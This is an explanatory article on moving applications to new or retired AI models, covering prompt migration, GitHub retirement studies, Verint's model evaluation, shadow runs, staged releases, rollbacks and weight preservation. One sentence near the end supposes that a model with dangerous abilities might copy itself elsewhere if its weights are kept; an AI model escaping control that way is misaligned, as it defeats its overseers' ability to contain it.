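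Restoring a part does not always undo the damage done while it was missing. Debian repaired OpenSSL by putting one line back, but every key the faulty version had generated was still weak, and the owners had to find and replace them all. An AI agent that sends money, deletes files or discloses private data creates the same problem. The burden of proof for removing a part should therefore depend on what the system can do while the part is missing, and a part that might protect against attackers deserves more caution than one that affects only the style of an answer.

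People who use a model through a supplier's service have no say in what the developer removes, but they can limit how much they rely on it. Because of the prompt injection results, Mowshowitz suggested that Opus 4.8's users might use Opus 4.7 for tasks with a high risk of attack. That works only while the supplier keeps the older model available.

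## Moving an application to a different model

Suppliers rarely keep an old model running for long, so most applications built on a commercial model eventually have to move to another one. A team that runs an open model may also have to move the same weights to new software or hardware. In both cases, the move is most likely to break constraints that the old setup met but nobody wrote down.

### The prompt as an unwritten specification

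People usually write a prompt by trial and error, adding instructions to fix what the model gets wrong until the answers are good enough. The finished prompt is therefore only a partial specification, because it leaves out whatever the old model did well without instructions.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) gives an example from Tursio, a company whose search software turns questions into database queries. One prompt, written for GPT-4-32k, was for extracting the filters in a question, such as a date range. It included some examples and instructions to write column names with underscores and without quotation marks. For GPT-4.1, the team had to add instructions to put the filters in square brackets, separated by commas, to return an empty list if there were no filters, and to infer columns that the question only implied. GPT-4-32k had worked without these additions, so they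 are a partial list of the undocumented constraints it had been satisfying.

OpenAI warned in its guide to GPT-4.1, quoted by Tripathi and colleagues, that the model follows instructions more closely and is less likely to infer unstated rules. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), considered it impossible to prevent every regression, especially where developers had tuned a prompt to an older model's quirks.

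### How developers respond when a model is retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied migrations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Kim searched for commits (saved batches of code changes) whose messages mentioned a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. In 3,933 cases, the shutdown had already happened.

Developers made 72% of those 3,933 commits after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 matched commits and judged that 62% were real migrations. Many of the rest only updated a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

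The evidence only partly supports Kim's description of these late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. Among real migrations after shutdown, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to a live service, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as tidying up. This suggests about a third of all migrations repaired something that had broken in use (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33). The true share may be higher, since developers don't always mention a failure.

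Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. By that estimate, doubling the notice would reduce the share of late migrations for Anthropic's models from 89% to about 75%. The individual retirements fit this pattern only loosely. The shares below are not corrected for false matches.

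| Retired model or service | Notice (days) | Commits after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Results with six months' notice ranged from 59% to 97%, so the case for longer notice depends heavily on the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building chatbots. Developers who used it had to rewrite code instead of changing a model's name, and this alone may have made them plan ahead. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between length of notice and lateness was −0.53 (*p* = 0.06).

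Developers edited source code in 94% of migrations, which Kim takes to mean that they had written the model's name there instead of in a separate settings file. The share is probably lower for applications in general, because a developer who keeps the name in a setting outside the shared files can change it without making a commit.

The amount of work varied widely between applications. The median migration added 6 lines for an application that only sent prompts and 693 for one that used a fine-tuned model, because the tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. The 693 figure is based on only 62 commits. In the smaller set that people had checked, the medians for fine-tuned models, agents and applications that retrieve documents were all between 224 and 411 lines.

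In 14 of 180 real migrations (8%), the failure was hard to notice because error-handling code had turned the supplier's error message into something that looked like normal output. One program for identifying breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

Few developers tested the new model's behaviour. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, 8% mentioned changing a prompt, and 16% of migrations changed a test file. Most developers appear to have changed only the model name, although upgrades like those that Xu and Wu tested can make individual answers worse while the average improves. Experience didn't seem to help developers migrate on time. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the commits were late both the first time and afterwards.

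The study covers only public code and only commits that name the retired model, so it leaves out companies' private software and applications that their owners abandoned. It also counts developers as late if they stopped using a model in time but cleaned up the code later.

### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI scheduled an unusually large group of models for retirement just after Kim's study. An August 2026 version of its *Deprecations* page listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, among others, for shutdown on 23 October, six months after the announcement. Four days after that date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the shutdown had gone ahead. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed these models among its upcoming retirements. Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications that failed, so it isn't clear whether six months' notice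 was enough.

When a base model shuts down, its fine-tuned versions do too. One user who replied to *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI's April announcement on its developer forum, objected especially to losing fine-tuned models that people had spent a lot of time adjusting. From 6 January 2027, even active customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stop working eight days later. Their owners will need to get the same behaviour from a prompt or train a model elsewhere. For that they need the original training examples and a record of the old model's answers, so they should save both before the shutdown.

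OpenAI also gave only three months' notice when it announced on 14 October that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its stated policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. One thread on OpenAI's forum is a request for the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

The recommended replacement can also change while a team is testing it. For GPT-5, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6.1 Sol in November. By 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Settings may not carry over. GPT-5 accepted a reasoning effort of "minimal", which isn't listed for two of the other recommended replacements, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

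OpenAI's service now returns a shutdown date for models that have one, so maintainers can get several months' warning from an automatic test that reads the date and fails ahead of it. The tests are safer stored outside the supplier's service. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation platform, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, in the middle of this series of retirements.

### Choosing a replacement at Verint

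*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes a more careful migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mostly for call-centre staff. The system gives a model a question and some source texts, and the model has to answer from those texts alone. The model returns its answer in XML, a format that marks each part with tags, and one part indicates when it can't answer. The old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn.

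Verint started with the 11 models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, then tested whether they could produce the XML consistently. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, couldn't, so Verint dropped them. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt fixed it.

The remaining candidates answered questions from a public set, HotpotQA, and from an internal set based on customer-service documents. The table gives results for the internal set. The changes in correctness are Verint's estimates, in percentage points relative to the old model.

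| Model | "I don't know" | Change in correctness (90% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (old) | 11.7% | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3% | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | Finalist |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | Too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2% | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | Chosen as main model |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.1% | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | Finalist |
| Nova Pro | 5.3% | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | Finalist |
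| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4.3% | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | Poor formatting |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.1% | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | Chosen for files |
| Nova Lite | 4.3% | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | No clear gain |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.3% | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | No clear gain |
| Nova Micro | 11.7% | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | Less correct |

Verint's written rule was to reject a model if its correctness was measurably lower than the old model's. In practice, Verint also rejected Nova Lite and Gemma because it couldn't show that they were better. This stricter standard makes sense when other candidates pass it.

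Both increases and decreases in refusals need checking. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but its rule rejects only models that refuse more often than the old one. Qwen3-32B refused about a quarter as often as the old model. If it had been guessing instead, Verint could have detected this only from the correctness score.

The team checked style by counting words and searching the answers for phrases it had learned to dislike, such as "according to". On the HotpotQA questions, the median answer fell from about 109 words with the old model to 49 with Nova 2 Lite and 18 with Nova Pro. The team did not use length to eliminate models, but a call-centre worker used to full paragraphs would notice the difference.

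The highest-scoring model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was expensive and unavailable in some regions. Qwen3-32B was cheap and was the only finalist available in every region, but it couldn't process files, so Verint added Nova 2 Lite to handle them. All the tests were in English, although the service works in several languages. For the other languages, Verint relied on the range of languages in the models' training and on published translation results for Qwen.

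### Correcting an automatic judge

Verint couldn't grade every answer by hand, so it used another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a judge. Three people graded a sample to find out how often the judge was wrong. On the internal set, the judge accepted 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 incorrect ones. After a standard adjustment for small samples, the share of correct answers it accepts, or true positive rate (TPR), is 0.905, and the share of incorrect answers it accepts, or false positive rate (FPR), is 0.375.

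If *p* is the real share of correct answers and *q* is the share that the judge accepts, then

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

which rearranges to

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of a model's answers. The corrected figure is (0.85 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375) ≈ 90%. It is higher because, in a set of 100 answers, the judge would wrongly reject about nine of the 90 correct ones and wrongly accept about four of the 10 incorrect ones.

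Both rates are uncertain because there are so few hand-graded answers. Verint's 90% intervals are 0.822 to 0.966 for the TPR and 0.191 to 0.577 for the FPR. The table shows what an observed 85% would become at different values of these rates.

| | FPR 0.191 | FPR 0.375 | FPR 0.577 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.822 | 104% | 106% | 111% |
| TPR 0.905 | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| TPR 0.966 | 85% | 80% | 70% |

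Results above 100% mean that those rates don't fit the observed score. The corners of the table also combine two unlikely extremes. A standard approximation gives a 90% interval from about 77% to the maximum of 100%, not including the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the TPR, because most of the answers are correct. Grading more answers by hand would narrow the interval.

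Comparing two models is safer than estimating the score of one. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the real difference is the observed difference divided by TPR − FPR. The correction changes the size of the gap but not which model is ahead. The error rates can differ if, for example, the judge is biased towards long answers and one model writes more, so the hand-graded sample should include plenty of answers from both.

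Unlike this formula, Verint's calculation assumes that each answer has an even chance of being correct before the judge's verdict, which pulls the estimates towards 50%. The judge accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Verint's method estimates that 60.8% were correct, whereas the formula gives about 84%. Verint's method also shrinks the gaps between models to roughly 30% of what the formula would give, so the order of the models in the earlier table is more reliable than the size of the differences.

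### Why Verint kept its prompt and Tursio rewrote its prompts

Verint had written its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku and expected to adapt it for Nova 2 Lite. The team tried two manual rewrites, an Amazon tool that rewrites prompts, and an automatic optimiser called MIPROv2. None was clearly better than the original on both the internal and public question sets. The optimiser's prompts improved estimated correctness on the internal set by 7 to 8 points, but they also raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from 2.1% to 6.4% or more, and the gain didn't appear on the public set.

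Tursio's old prompts, by contrast, did worse on newer models, passing every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models left out sorting instructions and invented column names, and GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read. Rewriting the prompts raised the score on GPT-4.1 to 100%. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the first migration took a couple of months.

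These results conflict less than they seem to. Tursio's loss was only 2 to 3 points, and most of Verint's intervals for the rewritten prompts are wider than that, so Verint could have had a similar loss without detecting it. Before it tried rewriting, Verint had also removed the models that handled its prompt worst and added examples for Qwen3-32B.

The main difference is that people read Verint's answers and can cope with an unusual sentence, whereas software processes Tursio's output. One user's question at Tursio also triggers 33 model calls on average. If each call independently had a 98% chance of success and all 33 had to succeed, only about 51% of questions (0.98³³) would be answered successfully. Tursio's real failures weren't spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how a small failure rate per call can compound across a chain. Verint's prompt also stated its output format explicitly,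 whereas Tursio's relied more on what GPT-4-32k would infer.

Tursio's scores of 100% warrant some caution because its developers had adjusted the prompts until every test passed. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests protect only the current workload, and added 110 questions based on customers' real use. Other teams could reasonably run the old prompt on the new model first and rewrite only the parts that fail, starting with any whose output goes to another program.

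### The same weights on different software

A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and the software that prepares its input and does the arithmetic, so keeping the weights does not remove the risk. According to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, which also describes the faulty workaround, misconfigured servers made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

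The chat template, which marks each speaker's turn, is a common source of trouble. If the new software leaves out the marker that usually ends the template and opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. If both the template and the tokenizer add the marker for the start of the text, the model receives it twice, which may not match its training. Neither mistake produces an error message.

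Small differences in format can have large effects. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in spacing, punctuation and capitalisation could change Llama 2 13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. This was an extreme case in an older model that had learned the task from examples in the prompt. In the same year, Hugging Face compared three programs that tested LLaMA 65B on the same exam questions. The model scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The programs differed in how they worded the prompt and determined which answer the model had chosen.

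A tokenizer can also change when somebody rewrites it for new software. In 2024, users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, noticed that Llama 3 got simple sums wrong, such as 3333 + 777. The program was splitting text, including long numbers, differently from Meta's own tokenizer, and the program's developers corrected this.

Images and sound go through similar preparation. Many image models expect the software to divide each brightness value by 255, subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. For red, the average is usually 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so a medium value of 128 becomes about 0.07. If the new software skips the division by 255, 128 becomes about 557. The model still returns a label, even though its training data contained no values that large.

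Numerical precision causes subtler changes. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the nearest representable numbers to 257 are 256 and 258, and the tie rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order of additions varies with the chip and batch size, and the small differences can change which word is most likely.

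The risk grows with the length of the answer. If each word had a 0.01% chance of changing in this way, an answer of 10,000 words would have a 63% chance of at least one change. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in 2025 on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They had the model always select the most likely word, and varied only the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of an answer by up to 9,000 tokens. 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation but needs more memory and time.

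A maintainer can check these parts separately, starting with checks that are simpler than comparing answers. Given the same conversation, the old and new software should produce exactly the same list of token numbers, and any difference is a fault to investigate. Prepared images should match closely. The maintainer can then compare the probabilities that both systems give for the next word on a fixed text, where small differences are normal and large ones suggest a fault. The characterization tests come last because answers vary for too many reasons to show where a problem began. The maintainer should save the old system's token lists and probabilities before switching it off.

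### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Some constraints can't be checked this way because they exist only in what users have come to value. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it the main model in ChatGPT. Consumers lost access to older models, including GPT-4o, as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, with no deprecation period (Willison, 2025). Users objected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could select it again.

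OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. No specification required a replacement to keep these traits. This is Hyrum's law applied to people instead of programs. Their dependence is harder to test for, because no program stops working when a model's conversational style changes.

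OpenAI said in January 2026 that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. The figure is a poor measure of how many people missed the model when it first disappeared, because only paying users had been able to choose it since the previous August, and many others had probably adapted or left by January.

These users missed some behaviour that OpenAI had reasons to change. According to Fortune, they felt that the newer GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's understanding, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. A maintainer who treated every complaint as a regression would have had to remove those safeguards.

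OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". Business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through the API for longer, and the remaining versions there are due to shut down in January 2027.

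## Releasing the change, undoing it and recording what was learned

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it still had the model and the capacity to run it. Any team that releases a changed model likewise needs to keep the old one and the capacity to run it, because real use reveals faults that tests miss. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

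OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use. Tests can therefore help a team choose between versions even when they don't accurately predict how often a fault will occur.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the software sends each real request to both versions, gives the user the old version's answer and stores the new version's answer for comparison. The maintainer can test the new version on all the traffic without exposing anyone to its mistakes, which is why *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests shadow runs for high-risk medical uses. Shadow runs can reveal changes in format, refusals, speed and cost on requests that nobody thought to include in the tests.

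They also expose rare faults quickly. About 30,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests, and a service with a million requests a month handles that many in less than a day.

The maintainer still has to recognise the fault. In ordinary software, any difference between the old and new output is worth checking, but a model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In Zhu and Zhang's test, about a fifth of the rankings changed between runs of the same model. At that rate, 30,000 requests would produce about 6,000 harmless differences, alongside an average of three real faults. The maintainer can do better by comparing specific properties that a program can check, such as dates and required fields, and by running the old version twice on a sample to measure its normal variation.

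A shadow run can't show how people would have responded to the new answers. In a long conversation, the history contains the old version's replies, so the run tests the new version only one reply at a time. If the new version asks for an order number where the old one answered immediately, the maintainer sees the question but not whether customers would have put up with it.

The method needs more changes for agents. If both versions could use the company's tools, a customer might receive two refunds, so the maintainer has to disconnect the new version's tools or simulate them. Results recorded from the old version's tools stop being useful once the new version does something different, such as looking up another customer's account, because there is no recorded result to give it.

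### Staged releases

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the team gives the new version to more users only if the measurements remain acceptable. Because people and programs now receive the new answers, the team can see whether users rephrase their questions more often or the payroll program rejects a date.

For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests releasing to 5–10% of traffic first and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. The table gives the chance that a service with a million requests a month would have at least one case of the 1-in-10,000 fault.

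| Share of traffic | Time | Requests to the new version | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 hours | 1,667 | 15% |
| 10% | 48 hours | 6,667 | 49% |
| 10% | 9 days | 30,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 18 days | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 90 days | 30,000 | 95% |

One or two days is enough to find common faults. A fault that affects one answer in 100 would appear about 17 times even in the smallest of these releases. To find rare faults, the team needs a longer release or a larger share.

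Releasing the change to a smaller share of requests means that fewer bad answers go out before the team notices a fault. If a fault affects 1% of answers and the team takes two days to notice it, a 5% release produces about 33 bad answers and a full release about 670. A smaller share doesn't reduce the number of rare faults that users meet during the first 30,000 requests, which averages three whatever the share.

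These figures assume that somebody notices every fault. If users report only one bad answer in ten, the team needs 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of hearing about the 1-in-10,000 fault, which takes six months at 5% of traffic. The team also needs more data when the old version has the same fault, but less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 7,700 requests to each version.

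Waiting doesn't help if the fault's trigger never occurs during the release, as with the invoice that arrives only in January. The maintainer can replay last January's requests and keep the old version available until the next January has passed.

The way a team divides its traffic can also hide a fault. Suppose the new version mishandles a kind of form that only one of the team's 200 customers submits. If the team gives the new version to a random 5% of customers, there is a 95% chance that this customer won't get it. Dividing individual requests at random would include some of those forms, but it could also switch models in the middle of a conversation. Dividing by conversation avoids both problems, although the results are harder to interpret if one customer's conversations affect each other.

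### When a trial period costs more than it saves

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested staged release on models that make predictions from changing data. Their system put each retrained model through a two-stage trial and restored the old model if the new one failed. They ran it on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial, and scored it by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

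When the score penalized retraining only as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. This is probably because an outdated model keeps making mistakes while its replacement is on trial. But the score weights all errors equally, so the result is weak evidence about releases that could cause a rare but severe failure.

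The researchers also point out that the data can change during the trial. A team that compares this week's new version with last week's old one may mistake a change in the requests for a change in the model, so both versions should run at the same time. Results may also arrive after the trial ends. If a lender learns only after six months whether a borrower has repaid, a 48-hour release can't measure how accurately the model predicts repayment.

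A staged release also requires control over when the change happens. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that suppliers sometimes change hosted models without changing the version number. They propose that customers write down how the model may behave, test it by category of risk and block updates that fail. But a customer can't block an update that the supplier has already applied, so the maintainer should also keep running the tests after release, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) advise in *AI Assurance*.

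### Replacing one function at a time

Programmers often replace an old system piece by piece, sending one kind of task to new code while the old code handles the rest. The programmer Martin Fowler named this approach after the strangler fig, a plant that gradually grows around a tree. The software around an AI model can do the same, for example by sending invoices to a new model and everything else to the old one. Programmers can't replace the model's weights piece by piece, because no separate group of weights handles invoices.

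This makes faults easier to locate. In the earlier example of Tursio's 33 model calls, a 98% success rate per call made about half of the questions fail, and any call could be responsible. If the team moves only one call to the new model and the others keep working, 2% of questions fail and the team knows which call is responsible.

A team that replaces a model gradually can miss faults that appear only after several functions have moved. A later step may have come to rely on details of the old model's output, such as how it abbreviates product names, and may fail when an earlier step changes. The team therefore has to test the whole chain after every move.

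If a program chooses which model gets each request, it may send some, say 2%, to the wrong one. That model needs to at least handle them safely, so the tests should include some misdirected requests. The team also has to pay for and maintain two models, and must finish the switch before the supplier withdraws the old one.

### Knight Capital's rollback

A botched software release cost Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million in one morning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains how this happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

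One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In July 2012, Knight added code to it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, but did not retest Power Peg.

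From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. Knight could learn little about the new function from these stages because the exchange's programme had not begun. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which sent orders to the market without stopping.

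Before trading opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers activated Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

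The rollback restored the old code but not the old inputs. A team makes the same mistake if it rewrites a prompt for a new model, then restores the old model but keeps the new prompt, a combination nobody has tested.

According to the SEC, a second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Knight also had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An agent needs similar protection, such as a limit on the number of payments it can make for one request. If it exceeds the limit, stopping it completely is safer than trying different versions while it continues to act.

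### What a model rollback leaves behind

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends rolling back the whole configuration, including any search index and data preparation the model depends on, instead of the model alone. For a language model, the rollback should also include the prompt and settings. Even a complete rollback doesn't remove what the new version has produced since its release.

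Some assistants store notes about users for later conversations. If the new version wrongly recorded that a customer had cancelled an order, the old version will read the same note after the rollback. The software should label each note with the version that wrote it, so the team can find and review the notes the new version wrote.

Search indexes cause a less visible problem when a team restores an old model. Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models give the same text different lists. For example, the old model might represent invoices as (1, 0) and recipes as (0, 1), while the new model does the opposite. If the team restores the old model but keeps the index built with the new one, a question about invoices will match recipes, and the software will report no error. The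 team therefore has to keep the old index and add to it any documents that have arrived since the release.

Restoring the old version does not change any other models trained on the new version's answers, such as a smaller model fine-tuned by another team. Somebody has to find those models, which requires a record of which models' answers each model was trained on, and then retrain them without the new version's answers.

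An automatic retraining system can also repeat the fault. Sadeghian and colleagues designed theirs to wait after a rollback, with different rules for bad data and for a model that performed worse. On one data stream, which they added after the main tests, the system started learning again when the end of the wait depended on its cause, but not when they used a single fixed waiting period.

Users and other programs may have adapted to the new version too, so a rollback after several weeks is also a migration and needs the same tests. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes a process for upgrading robots' software and makes the ability to recover a condition for accepting an upgrade. A team can rehearse the rollback during a staged release by returning the test group to the old version for an hour while keeping the notes that the new version stored.

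### Whether the old model will still exist

A team that runs an open model can keep its own copy of the weights and the software and settings needed to use them. Customers of a hosted service depend on the supplier to keep the old model available. Most of the migrations in Kim's study of GitHub happened after the old model's shutdown date, so those developers had no supported version to return to. A team that can't return to its old model should keep a second tested replacement ready.

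Developers lose access to a model when OpenAI shuts it down, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to those who need the model for longer. Large organisations that use ChatGPT can also turn on some older models for a transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Google sometimes redirects requests for retired models instead of rejecting them. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash would go to newer models from 1 December 2026. A rollback to Gemini 2.5 after that date would appear to succeed, but the answers would come from a newer model.

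Anthropic has made the clearest promise about keeping weights, pledging in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than he had seen from any other AI lab.

The pledge doesn't guarantee customers access to retired models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for every future model.

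In July 2026, a group of GPT-4o users called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

*On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could be reckless, because somebody might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. This concerns extreme cases, but it is a reason not to rely on an unconditional promise to keep weights.

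### A record for each constraint

By the time a release is complete, the maintainer has usually discovered some constraints that no document mentioned. European law seldom requires someone who fine-tunes a model to write them down, so the next maintainer will have them only if the team keeps its own record. Six fields are enough. This entry is an invented example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Answers to payroll requests give dates as year-month-day, such as 2026-03-04. |
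| Reason | The payroll program reads the first four characters as the year. It is not known whether the model's developers intended this format. |
| Evidence | All 3,000 stored answers from the old version used it. In a shadow run, 41 of 3,000 answers from the new version did not. |
| Test | Run 300 logged payroll requests ten times on each new version. Any other date format blocks the release. |
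| Owner | Head of payroll systems |
| Review date | 15 February 2027, after the January payroll, or earlier if the payroll program changes |

The evidence includes the number of answers so that a successor can apply the 3/*n* rule. The owner should be someone who would know if the constraint stopped mattering, often the person responsible for the program that depends on it. On the review date, the owner confirms the entry, changes it, or removes it and its test.

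Programmers already use a similar document, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. *Lore* (2026) lists its usual parts as a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. This format suits the maintainer's own choices, such as using an adapter instead of editing the weights, but it suits inherited behaviour less well because there may have been no decision to describe. A constraint record starts from what the model does, so it can be useful even if the reason is unknown. Its evidence and test also let a successor check the claim without trusting whoever wrote it.

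Evidence on whether teams keep decision records up to date is discouraging. Buchgeher and colleagues studied more than 900 GitHub projects that used them. About half had fewer than five records, which *Context Matters* (2026) takes as a sign that many teams give up after a trial. Some of these projects may have had few decisions to record. The study also found that adoption was growing and that, where records lasted, team members usually maintained them together. These figures don't measure how often people read the records or whether the records prevent faults.

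*Lore* warns that records kept in separate files routinely go out of date. It proposes putting constraints in commit messages, which stay attached to the change they describe. This works for constraints the programmer knows about when making the change. But a maintainer may discover a constraint years later, and adding it to the old message would require rewriting the project's history.

Knight's documents show the problem with separate files. The company had to keep a written description of its risk controls, but a year after the deadline the description was still incomplete and partly inaccurate. Staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could assess the controls.

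Linking each constraint record to its test should help, because the test's error message can then show the reason and owner listed in the record to anyone who breaks the constraint. This precaution is sensible but unproven, and it can't help with constraints that have no automated test.

A record can also be too narrow. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A maintainer who discovers that the payroll program depends on a date format should check every other program that reads dates from the model before closing the entry.
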